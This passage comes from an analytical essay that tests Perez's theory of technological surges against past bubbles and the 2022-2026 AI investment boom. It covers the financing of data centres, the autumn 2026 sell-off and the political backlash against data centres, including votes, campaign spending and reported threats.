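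The variance was still larger than a simple random process would predict, so innovations do cluster. But the clusters did not come at regular intervals, and one busy year did not make the next more likely to be busy. The published version of *Breaking the waves* therefore supports only the weakest form of the clustering claim. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that earlier writers had claimed more than the evidence supported.

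De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, reached a different result by fitting regular cycles to annual counts of innovations from 1764 to 1976. They found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The longest is close to Schumpeter's wave, but the data cover only about three and a half repetitions of it. Five cycles added together can also fit many different patterns, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

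Long swings can occur without clusters of innovations. Silverberg and a colleague built a model in which innovations arrive at random and firms gradually invest in the more profitable ones. It repeatedly produced fluctuations lasting 40 to 60 years, though at uneven intervals. If the real economy works like this, technology can drive long booms and slumps, but nobody can predict the next one by counting years from the last.

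### Freeman and Louçã's reply

Freeman and Louçã did not think the statistical evidence for long waves was good enough either, but they thought the problem lay in the statistics. During a technological revolution, new industries grow while old ones shrink, so total output may rise, fall or stay level. In OpenMind's *Culture, Values and the Long Waves of Capitalist Development*, Louçã cites Britain in the 1830s and 1840s and the United States in the 1880s, where output seems to have grown despite a difficult adjustment. He and Freeman preferred "reasoned history", their term for combining figures for particular industries with evidence on politics, institutions and culture. They looked for features that recur in every wave, such as exceptional profits for the first successful firms.

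Perez writes that long waves can be tested statistically, while great surges are a historical narrative. The surges repeat the same type of process but have lasted from less than 40 to more than 60 years.

The reply is fair as far as output is concerned. A new technology can transform how people work without showing up in national growth for decades, so the failure to find a 50-year wave in output doesn't refute Perez. But historians can also find recurring features in almost any set of events if they are free to decide afterwards what counts, and fixing the rules in advance limits that freedom. Silverberg similarly complains that Andrew Tylecote, another long-wave theorist, explains away every departure from the pattern.

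### The verdicts on five surges

| Surge | Crash | Extremism | Settlement | Order of events in the core country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton and canals, 1771 | Hit | Partial hit: wrong country | Partial hit: too late | Crash, then machine-breaking 18 years later and reform after 39 |
| Railways, 1829 | Hit | Partial hit: wrong countries | Hit | Chartist unrest and the first reforms came before the crash |
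| Steel, 1875 | Hit | Partial hit: wrong country | Hit | Farmers' revolt and laws against Black voters began before the crash |
| Mass production, 1908 | Hit | Partial hit: wrong country | Hit | Ku Klux Klan peaked before the crash; reform followed it |
| Computing, 1971 | Hit | Partial hit: wrong country | Miss so far | Quiet after the first crash, populism after the second, no settlement |
| Total | 5 hits | 5 partial hits | 3 hits, 1 partial hit, 1 miss so far | No full sequence |

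Crashes and settlements fit the model fairly well, but extremism does not. An extremist surge followed the crash somewhere in all five cases, but never clearly in the core country. These partial matches are weak evidence, because an armed rising or an extremist success happens somewhere in the world in most decades. The German case is the exception, since the American slump did help the Nazis.

The order of events is also a problem, because unrest or extremism in the core country began before the crash in the railway, steel and mass-production surges. This fits Perez's other account better.

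Some of the verdicts are debatable. Counting the southern campaign against Black voters would give the steel surge a full sequence, and counting the Chartist revival of 1848 would give the railway surge one, for a total of two out of five. No similar change would complete the sequence for the cotton or mass-production surges.

### Whether the crashes could be chance

Five crashes out of five looks impressive, but financial crises were common. Many economists in the nineteenth century believed that one came about every ten years. If crises happen at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in T years is

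1 − e^(−rT)

If crises average one a decade (r = 0.1 per year), the probability that a ten-year window contains at least one is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. The probability that five separate windows all contain one is 0.63^5, or about 10%.

The window for the crash runs from 15 to 30 years after each surge begins. That 15-year length raises the chance that a given window contains a crisis to 78%, and the chance that all five do to 28%. If crises came exactly every ten years, every window would contain at least one.

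The answer depends heavily on what counts as a crisis. Kenny, Lennard and Turner list eight national banking crises in Britain between 1750 and 1938, about one every 24 years.

| Average time between crises | One 10-year window | Five 10-year windows | One 15-year window | Five 15-year windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 63% | 10% | 78% | 28% |
| 24 years, from the British list | 35% | 0.5% | 47% | 2% |

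The 2% figure shouldn't be used to rule out chance, because it is based on the rate of serious banking crises in Britain. One of the five hits, the crash of 2000, was not a serious banking crisis, and the last three hits came from the United States, where the rate may have been different. For the two British surges alone, the probability that both windows would contain a crisis by chance is about 22%. Turner's own, stricter list has only two major crises in two centuries, which would make a chance hit rare, but neither crisis falls in the window of a British surge.

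A fairer test would use only crashes in the shares of new-technology companies, which were less common than crises in general but still not rare. British railway shares boomed and fell in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s, and Perez's table includes only the collapse of the 1840s.

### Dating a surge by its crash

The chance calculation favours the model in one respect, because it assumes that someone chose the windows without knowing when the crashes happened. Perez writes that the collapse of the bubble is one of the few dates she can pinpoint, and she uses it to mark the break between the two halves of a surge, so a crash comes in the middle by definition. The 15-to-30-year window has the same weakness, because it is based on the gaps in her table. Where there were several crashes, as in the steel surge, Perez also had to choose one. Five hits were almost guaranteed when the windows and crashes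 were chosen this way.

An independent date for the middle of a surge would avoid this circularity. Silverberg notes that, on the usual S-shaped path of adoption, a technology affects the economy most when it has spread halfway. Researchers could estimate that date for railways, cars or computers without looking at share prices, and then check whether a crash came near it. They would also need to choose the technologies without knowing which ones had bubbles, because otherwise they might leave out technologies that spread without one.

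Even with better dates, five cases would be too few to establish a rule. If only 55% of technological revolutions led to a crash, five out of five would still do so by chance about one time in 20. The lack of extremist surges in the core country is equally weak evidence, because zero out of five would happen just as often if such a surge followed 45% of crashes. Three of the four completed technological surges had a settlement in time, which would happen about one time in 20 even if only a quarter of crashes led to one. These calculations also treat the cases as independent, although Britain or the United States was a core country in all of them and each generation of reformers learned from the last.

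The evidence on how economic losses affect politics is much stronger, because it comes from comparisons within each case, such as between English parishes in the Swing riots or between Hungarian districts after 2008. Those findings do not depend on whether 50-year waves exist or on how turning points are dated.

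## The AI investment boom, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, technology companies were building data centres so fast that central banks compared it with the telecoms boom of the 1990s. Whether the model's claimed sequence predicts a crash next depends on where AI belongs in it, and the model allows AI to be placed at several points.

### Where AI falls in the sequence

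In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) places AI within the computer revolution rather than at the start of a new one. She calls it a possible third leap, after the microprocessor and the internet, because it depends on both. She compares it to plastics. In the 1930s manufacturers realized what nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber could do, and the new materials soon reached every industry and hurt countries that exported natural ones. In her model no single technology makes a revolution, and plastics were one branch of mass production.

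On this reading, AI has arrived at the turning point of the computer age. Perez considers today's populism typical of that stage and expects a golden age only if governments rein in finance and steer investment towards greener and fairer growth. Battelle, in *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?*, agrees with her and suggests that AI may itself mark the turning point if its benefits reach more than a small elite.

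Perez's other examples make the question less clear. Bessemer steel appeared in the 1860s, midway through the railway surge, and became the core of the next surge. She accepts that AI could do the same, perhaps together with biotechnology and new materials. Plastics also did not set off an investment boom of this size in the 1930s, which weakens the comparison with AI.

Many technology executives say that AI has already started a new age, which would make it the sixth surge in Perez's model. This claim has implications for regulation because, in that model, governments stand back in the early decades of a surge while investors experiment, and write new rules once the technology is better understood. Battelle suspects that executives favour this view because it suits them.

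AI could also be the last phase of the computer age. The computer surge began in 1971 and should end by 2031, so little of it is left if Stratechery is right that its golden age followed the dot-com crash. AI would then mainly strengthen companies that already dominate, until they ran out of profitable uses for it. *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break* (Labia, 2026) uses Kondratiev's 50-year waves to describe the boom as a late-stage mania, though the evidence that output moves in such waves is weak.

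AI that could do most work, including AI research, would not fit the series. In every earlier surge, people invented the improvements, and workers who lost one trade could in time move to another. If AI systems did the research, progress would no longer depend on the number of trained scientists, and new industries might need few workers. Perez's model does not cover how fast such a change would happen or what would follow it.

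The table applies the earlier rule that a crash should come 15 to 30 years after a surge begins.

| Reading | When the crash should come | What an AI crash in 2027 would be |
|---|---|---|
| AI belongs to the computer surge, now at its turning point | 1986 to 2001 | Another stage of a turning point that began in 2000 |
| AI opened a sixth surge in 2022 | 2037 to 2052 | An early setback, like the fall in railway shares in 1837 |
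| AI is the last phase of the computer surge | 1986 to 2001 | A crash between two surges, like that of 1873 |
| AI that can do most work falls outside the series | No prediction | No evidence for or against the sequence |

### A 50-year sequence at the speed of AI

These dates assume that AI spreads about as slowly as railways or cars did, but its sales have grown much faster. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, more than double the figure a year before (Croucher, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, 2026). OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year by the end of that month (The Brussels Times, *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal).

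If every stage happened five times as fast as in Perez's model, a crash would come three to six years after 2022, extremism would grow within two years of the crash, and a settlement would follow within four.

Investors and engineers might keep to such a timetable, but legislatures probably could not. The main New Deal laws came four to nine years after the 1929 crash, and the American reforms that followed the panic of 1893 came 13 to 20 years after it. If AI changes greatly every year or two, a law could be out of date before it takes effect. The stages would then overlap, and people would lose work to newer systems while politicians were still arguing about older ones.

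But a fast-improving technology does not always produce a short surge. Engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, yet the computer surge is the longest in Perez's series, as Wladawsky-Berger points out. Companies had to reorganize their work before computers were much use. AI may shorten that delay if it can do some of the reorganizing, but data centres still need land, construction workers and power lines.

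The theory is also harder to test if its supporters can choose how much faster the sequence now runs, because they can then make it fit a crash in almost any year.

### What the companies spend and earn

In August 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that the data-centre build-out was less than half the size of the American housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). That puts it below 3.3% of GDP, or at most about $1 trillion a year. The European Central Bank (ECB) cites forecasts that the biggest American technology companies will have spent about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030.

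If the $5.5 trillion buys buildings and equipment that last ten years on average, the owners would need to earn $550 billion a year, after paying for electricity and staff, to get their money back. OpenAI's revenue, which was nearly 20% below the company's own target, is less than a tenth of that, although the large cloud companies also earn money from AI.

Ten years is a generous assumption for the life of the chips, because newer ones can make them uncompetitive within a few years. This weakens Perez's argument that bubbles leave something useful behind. Victorian railway lines carried trains for a century, and the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s could sit unused until customers needed them. After an AI crash, the buildings and power connections would keep their value much better than the chips.

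### From profits to borrowed money

The companies that run the biggest cloud data centres, known as hyperscalers, at first paid for most of their data centres out of profits. That changed in 2026, when free cash flow (the cash left after investment) turned negative at most of them.

The Federal Reserve examined the borrowing closely for the first time in its Financial Stability Report of November 2026. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of the bonds issued in 2026 by creditworthy companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6% in 2023.

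The Fed also counted more than $3 trillion in commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) do not record as debt. Over $1 trillion of this was for signed leases that had not yet begun. The rest was guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a customer to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. The ECB used a different method, also included Anthropic, and counted more than $4 trillion.

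For example, Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana was built by a joint venture 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, so the full debt stayed off Meta's balance sheet (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). In deals of this kind, the data centre's owner borrows against the rent that a large technology company has promised to pay. American accounting rules do not require the tenant to record the lease as a liability until it starts using the building.

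The totals are not directly comparable with debt, because they are maximum amounts, many of them due years from now, and much of the money will buy computing capacity. But if AI earns less than expected, the companies will still have to pay.

It is less clear who would bear the losses. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), but that figure includes big technology companies and electricity utilities as well as risky developers. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier debt. The Fed described the banking system as sound, but Fed governor Michael Barr warned that a sell-off could be worse because investors cannot easily tell where the risk lies.

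The history of leveraged bubbles suggests that this borrowing matters more for politics than share prices do. If AI shares fell and nobody defaulted, the political reaction might resemble the muted one after the dot-com crash of 2000, but if defaults spread to insurers and banks, it would be closer to the backlash after the 2008 financial crisis.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the demand for chips comes from customers that the chipmakers finance. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid anything yet. The deal makes sense if people later pay the AI company for its services. If they don't, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

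Nvidia owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, a company that buys chips and rents out their computing power. Chipmakers also promise lenders that chips used as collateral will keep a certain value, which makes it easier for customers to borrow. Alphabet and Amazon report income when their stakes in Anthropic rise in value. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

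### Railways, the internet and AI compared

| Measure | Railways, 1840s | Internet and telecoms, 1990s | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | About 7% of national income in 1847 | A pace that AI may soon pass | Below 3.3% of GDP |
| Earnings | New lines earned 25 to 50% less than promoters forecast | American profits outside finance roughly flat | Hyperscalers' profits near forecasts, OpenAI's revenue nearly 20% below target |
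| Money owed | Shareholders paid under 10% at first and owed the rest | Telecoms companies borrowed heavily, and many went bankrupt | Over $3 trillion of commitments outside the seven companies' recorded debt |
| Suppliers' finance | Some builders took payment in shares, mostly in the 1860s | Equipment makers lent to their customers | Chipmakers invest in customers and guarantee collateral |
| Share prices | Doubled in under three years | Nasdaq average above 200 times earnings | S&P 500 above its median ratio to earnings |

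The comparisons of investment pace and share prices with the past come from the Fed's report, which 樊 (2026) summarized in *美联储重磅报告* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In the year before the report, expected earnings rose faster than share prices, so the ratio of prices to expected earnings fell. In the late 1990s share prices soared while profits stood still, so on this measure the AI boom looks much healthier.

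The AI boom looks worse on debt than it did a year earlier. Leases that have not yet begun resemble the unpaid instalments on Victorian railway shares, since both let investors commit far more money than they had handed over. But the railway commitments came from thousands of private shareholders, some of whom could not pay, whereas most of the AI commitments come from some of the world's most profitable companies.

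A few large companies also dominate the stock market. The ECB called this "extreme market concentration", according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). On 4 December 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1.5% even though more of its shares rose than fell. Anyone saving for retirement in an index fund therefore has a large stake in AI, perhaps without having chosen it, whereas Victorian savers generally had to choose to buy railway shares.

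### Bubble or not

Economists who think AI is in a bubble mostly doubt that the companies doing the spending will keep the profits. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), a conversation published in mid-November, Paul Krugman discussed the arguments with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, who had both led the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. Bernstein called AI "probably a bubble" because spending had outrun any plausible forecast of earnings, and said the borrowing had added to his worries.

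Furman explained why competition could keep profits low. People once chose the dominant search engine or social network because it was the best or because everyone else used it, but they can easily switch between AI models. Older models are also good enough for most purposes, so many customers may not pay extra for the latest one. Krugman added that the internet changed the economy, but the companies that spent the most on it captured little of the gain.

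These arguments are about who profits from AI, not whether it works. Bernstein expects it to raise productivity considerably. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, had made a similar point in July when he said that the internet turned out better than anyone imagined and the dot-com bubble happened anyway (Pearl, 2026, *What Went on at This Meeting of Powerful Central Bankers*).

Other officials were more relaxed. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, said at the same meeting that the AI revolution was only in its "first to second inning". Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund worried less about share prices than about how supervisors would check loan decisions made by AI. In August John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said that he did not see "a bubble kind of situation", only great enthusiasm among investors trying to work out how large AI's benefits would be. The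 borrowing did not worry him much either, because the companies managing it had high earnings. He spoke before the autumn sell-off, but in November the ECB still found that the hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations.

Furman was cautious about calling a bubble because he had wrongly called one before. In April 2017, he thought Tesla's share price was absurd because the company was worth more than Ford or General Motors while making about a hundredth as many cars. The price has since risen by about 2,000%. Krugman also noticed little of the popular enthusiasm of earlier bubbles, when bars showed financial news instead of sport.

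Furman was also cautious because a small chance of an enormous profit can justify a high price. Suppose a company has a one in ten chance of becoming worth $10 trillion by building AI that does most of the world's work, and will otherwise be worth nothing. A fair price today is $1 trillion, but nine times out of ten its shareholders will lose everything. Investors could therefore be rational and still face a crash.

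There is better evidence that the financing has become fragile than that prices are irrational. Companies' accounts show what they have promised to pay, but the right price depends on profits that nobody can predict. Slok argued in July that AI would threaten financial stability whether it did better or worse than expected.

### No crash by early December 2026

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, peaked at 31,361 in October. Technology shares fell for two days running at the end of the month amid worries about AI spending nearing $1 trillion, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). By 6 November the Nasdaq was in a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a peak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*,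 notes that American voters had just backed limits on data centres, so the political backlash had begun without a crash.

The worst week came in mid-November, when the Nasdaq fell 10% and its companies lost over $4 trillion in market value. AI was one cause, but interest rates were also rising, and Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia over a personal scandal involving a suspected Chinese agent. The Nasdaq-100 rose more than 6% on 23 November, the day Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, but ended the month about 13% below its peak, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026).

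Prices fell again on 4 December after news that OpenAI had missed its revenue target. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that Nvidia fell about 8% and CoreWeave about 12% that day. The Nasdaq-100 closed near 26,850, based on figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026). That was about 14% below its October peak but about 6% above its level at the start of the year.

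A fall of that size is not a crash by the standard applied to the earlier surges. Railway shares lost 64% after 1845, the Dow Jones 89% after 1929 and the Nasdaq 78% after 2000. No large bank or technology company had failed because of AI. But crashes can start slowly. Railway shares fell only 18% in the first six weeks of the 1845 decline and reached their low four years later.

If the decline becomes a crash in 2027, whether it fits Perez's timetable will depend on which start date is chosen. The crash would come 56 years after the computer surge began and five years after ChatGPT's release, both outside the 15-to-30-year window. But a supporter of the model could date the AI surge from 2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods at recognizing images, which would put the crash just inside the window, at 15 years.

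## Political reaction to AI, 2023 to 2026

The political reaction to AI began well before AI shares fell. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike over AI in 2023, and by November 2026 American towns were voting to keep out AI data centres. Most of this opposition was peaceful and local, though a few people turned to threats and violence.

### Early strikes and polls

In May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, about 11,500 American film and television writers began a strike that lasted nearly five months. They mainly wanted better pay from streaming services, but they also demanded limits on AI. The studios eventually agreed not to make writers use it. Actors struck from July to November, partly to stop studios from making digital copies of them without consent and payment. Both groups had strong unions, unlike most office workers exposed to AI.

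The wider public also grew more worried. Half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, according to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026). Republicans had been the more worried party for years, but by November 2025 Democrats were just as worried. In a Gallup survey of people aged 14 to 29, the share who felt excited about AI fell 14 points in a year to 22%, while the share who felt angry rose nine points to 31%.

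These polls measure how widespread the worry is, but not how much people would do about it. People who dislike AI can still use it every day and base their vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries.

### Why data centres became the target

An accountant who fears being replaced by AI has no obvious place to object, but people can object to a data centre because it usually needs permission from a local council. Data centres also use a great deal of electricity and often water. American electricity costs rose by 42% between 2019 and early 2026, according to a Brookings Institution estimate cited in the Miami Herald article. Data centres were only one cause of that increase, and other prices also rose sharply in those years, but data centres were easy to blame.

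In Saline Township, Michigan, the board voted against rezoning farmland for a $16 billion data centre that a developer wanted to build for Oracle and OpenAI. The developer sued, the two sides settled, and construction went ahead. Residents then tried to recall board members, and the township treasurer resigned in May 2026, citing death threats. After the council in Festus, Missouri, approved a data centre, voters replaced every incumbent who was up for re-election.

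Opponents delayed or stopped at least 75 American data center projects worth more than $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Data Center Watch reported by Fortune (2026). That roughly matched the scale of opposition in all of 2025. The total includes delayed projects that may still go ahead, so it overstates what opponents achieved. Companies were also proposing more projects, so the number of disputes could have risen even if towns were no more hostile than before.

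More than 500 towns have restricted data centre construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause construction of the largest data centres. Other states sided with developers. Fortune (2026) reports that West Virginia reduced local governments' power over data centres in 2025, and that officials in Hood County, Texas, rejected a six-month pause after a state senator asked the attorney general to intervene.

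European governments also restricted data centres. According to The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), Amsterdam banned new ones until at least 2030, and Germany confined new ones above 70 megawatts to two locations because its grid was congested. These restrictions look more like planning decisions than responses to mass anger.

There is less evidence from Asia. Protesters in Nepal burned a data centre in Kathmandu in 2025, but it was not an AI site, and The Soufan Center (2025) links the protests to inequality, corruption and unemployment.

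### The votes of 3 November 2026

Voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres on the day of the midterm elections. They chose the more restrictive option in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election reference site Ballotpedia.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Approved |
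| Partial bans, such as bans on large data centres only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month pauses | 3 | Approved |
| Rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning and other steps to allow data centres | 6 | Defeated |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated, the only result that favoured developers |

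Nine of the 40 restrictive results were non-binding. The places that voted were also not a random sample. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and towns where few people object to data centres have little reason to vote on them.

In exit polls, large majorities of voters opposed a data centre in their own community, both nationally and in every closely fought Senate race, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This does not necessarily mean that they opposed AI itself, since people also fight prisons and wind farms near their homes without wanting to abolish them.

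The issue's effect on the national result is harder to tell. CBS News found that more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their decision, though other issues mattered more. The economy was voters' biggest concern in NBC's exit polls (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats. But most Republicans opposed them too and still voted Republican, so the issue probably persuaded few of them to switch parties.

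In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". A poll the month before had found that 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building them, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). But Democrats did well almost everywhere on election day. They gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, by Ballotpedia's count two days later, so Brown might have won without the issue.

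### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and investors tried to influence the same elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who favoured more regulation.

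Sledge (2026) tracked the spending in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an article for The Intercept. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million went to the Democratic primary for a single seat in New York City, where Alex Bores was running. Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the state legislature, lost in June but said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

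AI groups spent more cautiously in the autumn. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, most of the Republicans the groups backed lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest general-election bet. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

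Republicans without money from AI industry groups also lost in large numbers, so the results do not show that voters punished candidates for taking it. They show only that the money could not protect candidates in a bad year for their party. The losses may still change how politicians behave. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that the cryptocurrency industry's similar groups owe much of their influence in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them, and that this fear fades when the candidates they back lose.

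### Sanders and Bannon

The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon spoke at the same conference in Washington on 15 September, seven weeks before the election. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, organized the conference and called it the "Pro-Human Assembly". In March the institute had published 33 principles, including one that humans must stay in charge of AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

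Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both wanted stricter rules and attacked the power of technology companies. Sanders told the companies' chief executives to stop funding super PACs against candidates who favoured safeguards, and Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". They disagreed about China: Sanders wanted a treaty with Beijing to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

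Each man's policy could defeat the other's. China has little reason to agree to a pause proposed by a country that is trying to deny it chips, and an embargo meant to win a race gives American companies a reason to speed up. The alliance could probably agree on domestic rules, such as who pays for power lines, more easily than on how fast AI should advance.

### What parties say about AI and work

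*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analyzes 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. The two political scientists used a language model to find passages about AI and work, and to classify whether speakers saw a threat or an opportunity and what they wanted governments to do. Their statistical models accounted for differences between countries, parties and years.

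| Response to AI at work | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Encourage and invest in AI | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict it | 21.8% |
| Train workers | 20.6% |
| Compensate people who lose out | 2.3% |

Speeches about AI and work became more common, but even in 2026 they made up less than 1% of all speeches. The radical left most clearly supported restrictions. Greens were evenly divided between encouraging AI and regulating it, and social democrats leaned towards encouraging it. Radical-right parties, like conservatives and liberals, treated AI mainly as an opportunity, although workers exposed to robots had been more likely to vote for the radical right.

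Speeches are an imperfect guide to what a party will do. Parties in government were more enthusiastic about AI than those in opposition, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology, so some parties may change their position on AI when they enter or leave government. The study also covers only AI and work, which leaves out most of the argument over data centres.

### The value people place on work

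The lack of interest in compensation would matter less if money could replace what people get from a job. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the pay, a third for the work itself, 23% for the company of other people and 17% for the status. These proportions were similar for rich and poor and for manual and office workers.

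The survey also asked how large a guaranteed income people would want in exchange for giving up their job. Most would leave for an income equal to their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it.

People who worked mainly for pay were generally the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics. But among people who expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry, pessimism rose most steeply in those who valued work for other reasons. These people also became much more likely to see the political system as "rigged". This fits the earlier evidence that fear of losing status, not only income, draws voters to populists.

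The survey cannot show that fear of AI caused these views, since people who already distrust politics may also be more likely to fear AI. Google DeepMind, the AI company where Jacobs works, helped fund the survey, though the results are unflattering to the industry.

The survey measured attitudes, not votes. No study yet seems to have compared how places exposed and unexposed to AI voted, as researchers did for robots. Such a comparison would be difficult this soon, because few elections have taken place since companies began using AI widely. AI's effect on votes would also be hard to isolate, because AI affects many educated office workers in large cities, whose politics differ from those of factory towns for reasons unrelated to technology.

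### Which grievances move people to act

People object to AI for several reasons, and the most common worries have not always produced the most action.

| Grievance | Evidence of concern | Action by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power bills, water and land | Seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre nearby | Dozens of local votes, delayed projects, defeated councillors |
| Jobs | 40% of Americans feared losing theirs to technology, up from 28% two years before | Strikes in a few unionized trades |
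| Children | Parents and teachers worried about chatbots and learning | Lawsuits by bereaved parents, pressure for age limits |
| Concentrated wealth | A theme for both Sanders and Bannon | Speeches and proposals, and part of the data-centre protests |
| Loss of human control | More than 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly | Petitions, conferences and small protests |

Local harms from data centres have mobilized the most people by far. Electricity and water were the main topics in a year of social media posts against data centres collected by The Soufan Center. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the ballot results partly to Black environmental campaigners' years of organizing over pollution. Residents knew whom to blame, had a council meeting to attend and could win within months, whereas a worker who fears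 losing a job in three years has none of these advantages.

Some people probably voted against local data centres because they had other worries about AI, such as jobs or billionaires, and water is an easier argument to make at a planning meeting. If so, cheaper electricity or better cooling would remove only some of the opposition.

### Threats and violence

News reports from 2026 describe about half a dozen serious incidents. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had voted for a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, according to prosecutors, a man who had written that AI threatened human extinction attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In June police arrested five people over an alleged plot to attack a sporting event at the White House. The group's grievances included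 data centres, government corruption and American support for Israel.

There were also attacks on property. Activists targeted a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands in July, and protesters vandalized an AI laboratory in September (Wilkins 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). Threats against local officials were more common than attacks. Police also arrested residents at public meetings (Gliha and Freeman 2026, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*), but an arrest at a heated meeting is not evidence of extremism.

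The Soufan Center, which studies political violence, searched mainly X and Reddit from July 2025 to July 2026. It found hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of all the posts against data centres. Most direct threats of violence were against buildings and equipment, and many others seemed to be rhetoric. Its researchers expect more trouble if public anger keeps growing. The Miami Herald reported that police intelligence analysts in Philadelphia also expected extremists to target data centres more often, but had no specific information about plans against local sites.

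Extremism researchers do not think these cases amount to a movement. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* stresses that the April cases involve unproven allegations and no single ideology. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* warns against treating all opposition to AI as dangerous. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada told Newsweek that he sees shared grievances rather than an organized movement. He worries most about local officials, because their addresses are public and they have no bodyguards, while technology executives are well protected.

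It is hard to say how much AI added to the danger. Threats against American officials had already risen sharply in 2025, according to Princeton SPIA (2026), and some of the people involved might have turned to violence over something else. The way companies talk about AI may also add to the danger. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports a concern that people feel desperate when they hear that AI is both disruptive and inevitable.

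The violence so far is tiny compared with the Swing riots of 1830.

### Whether the backlash will succeed

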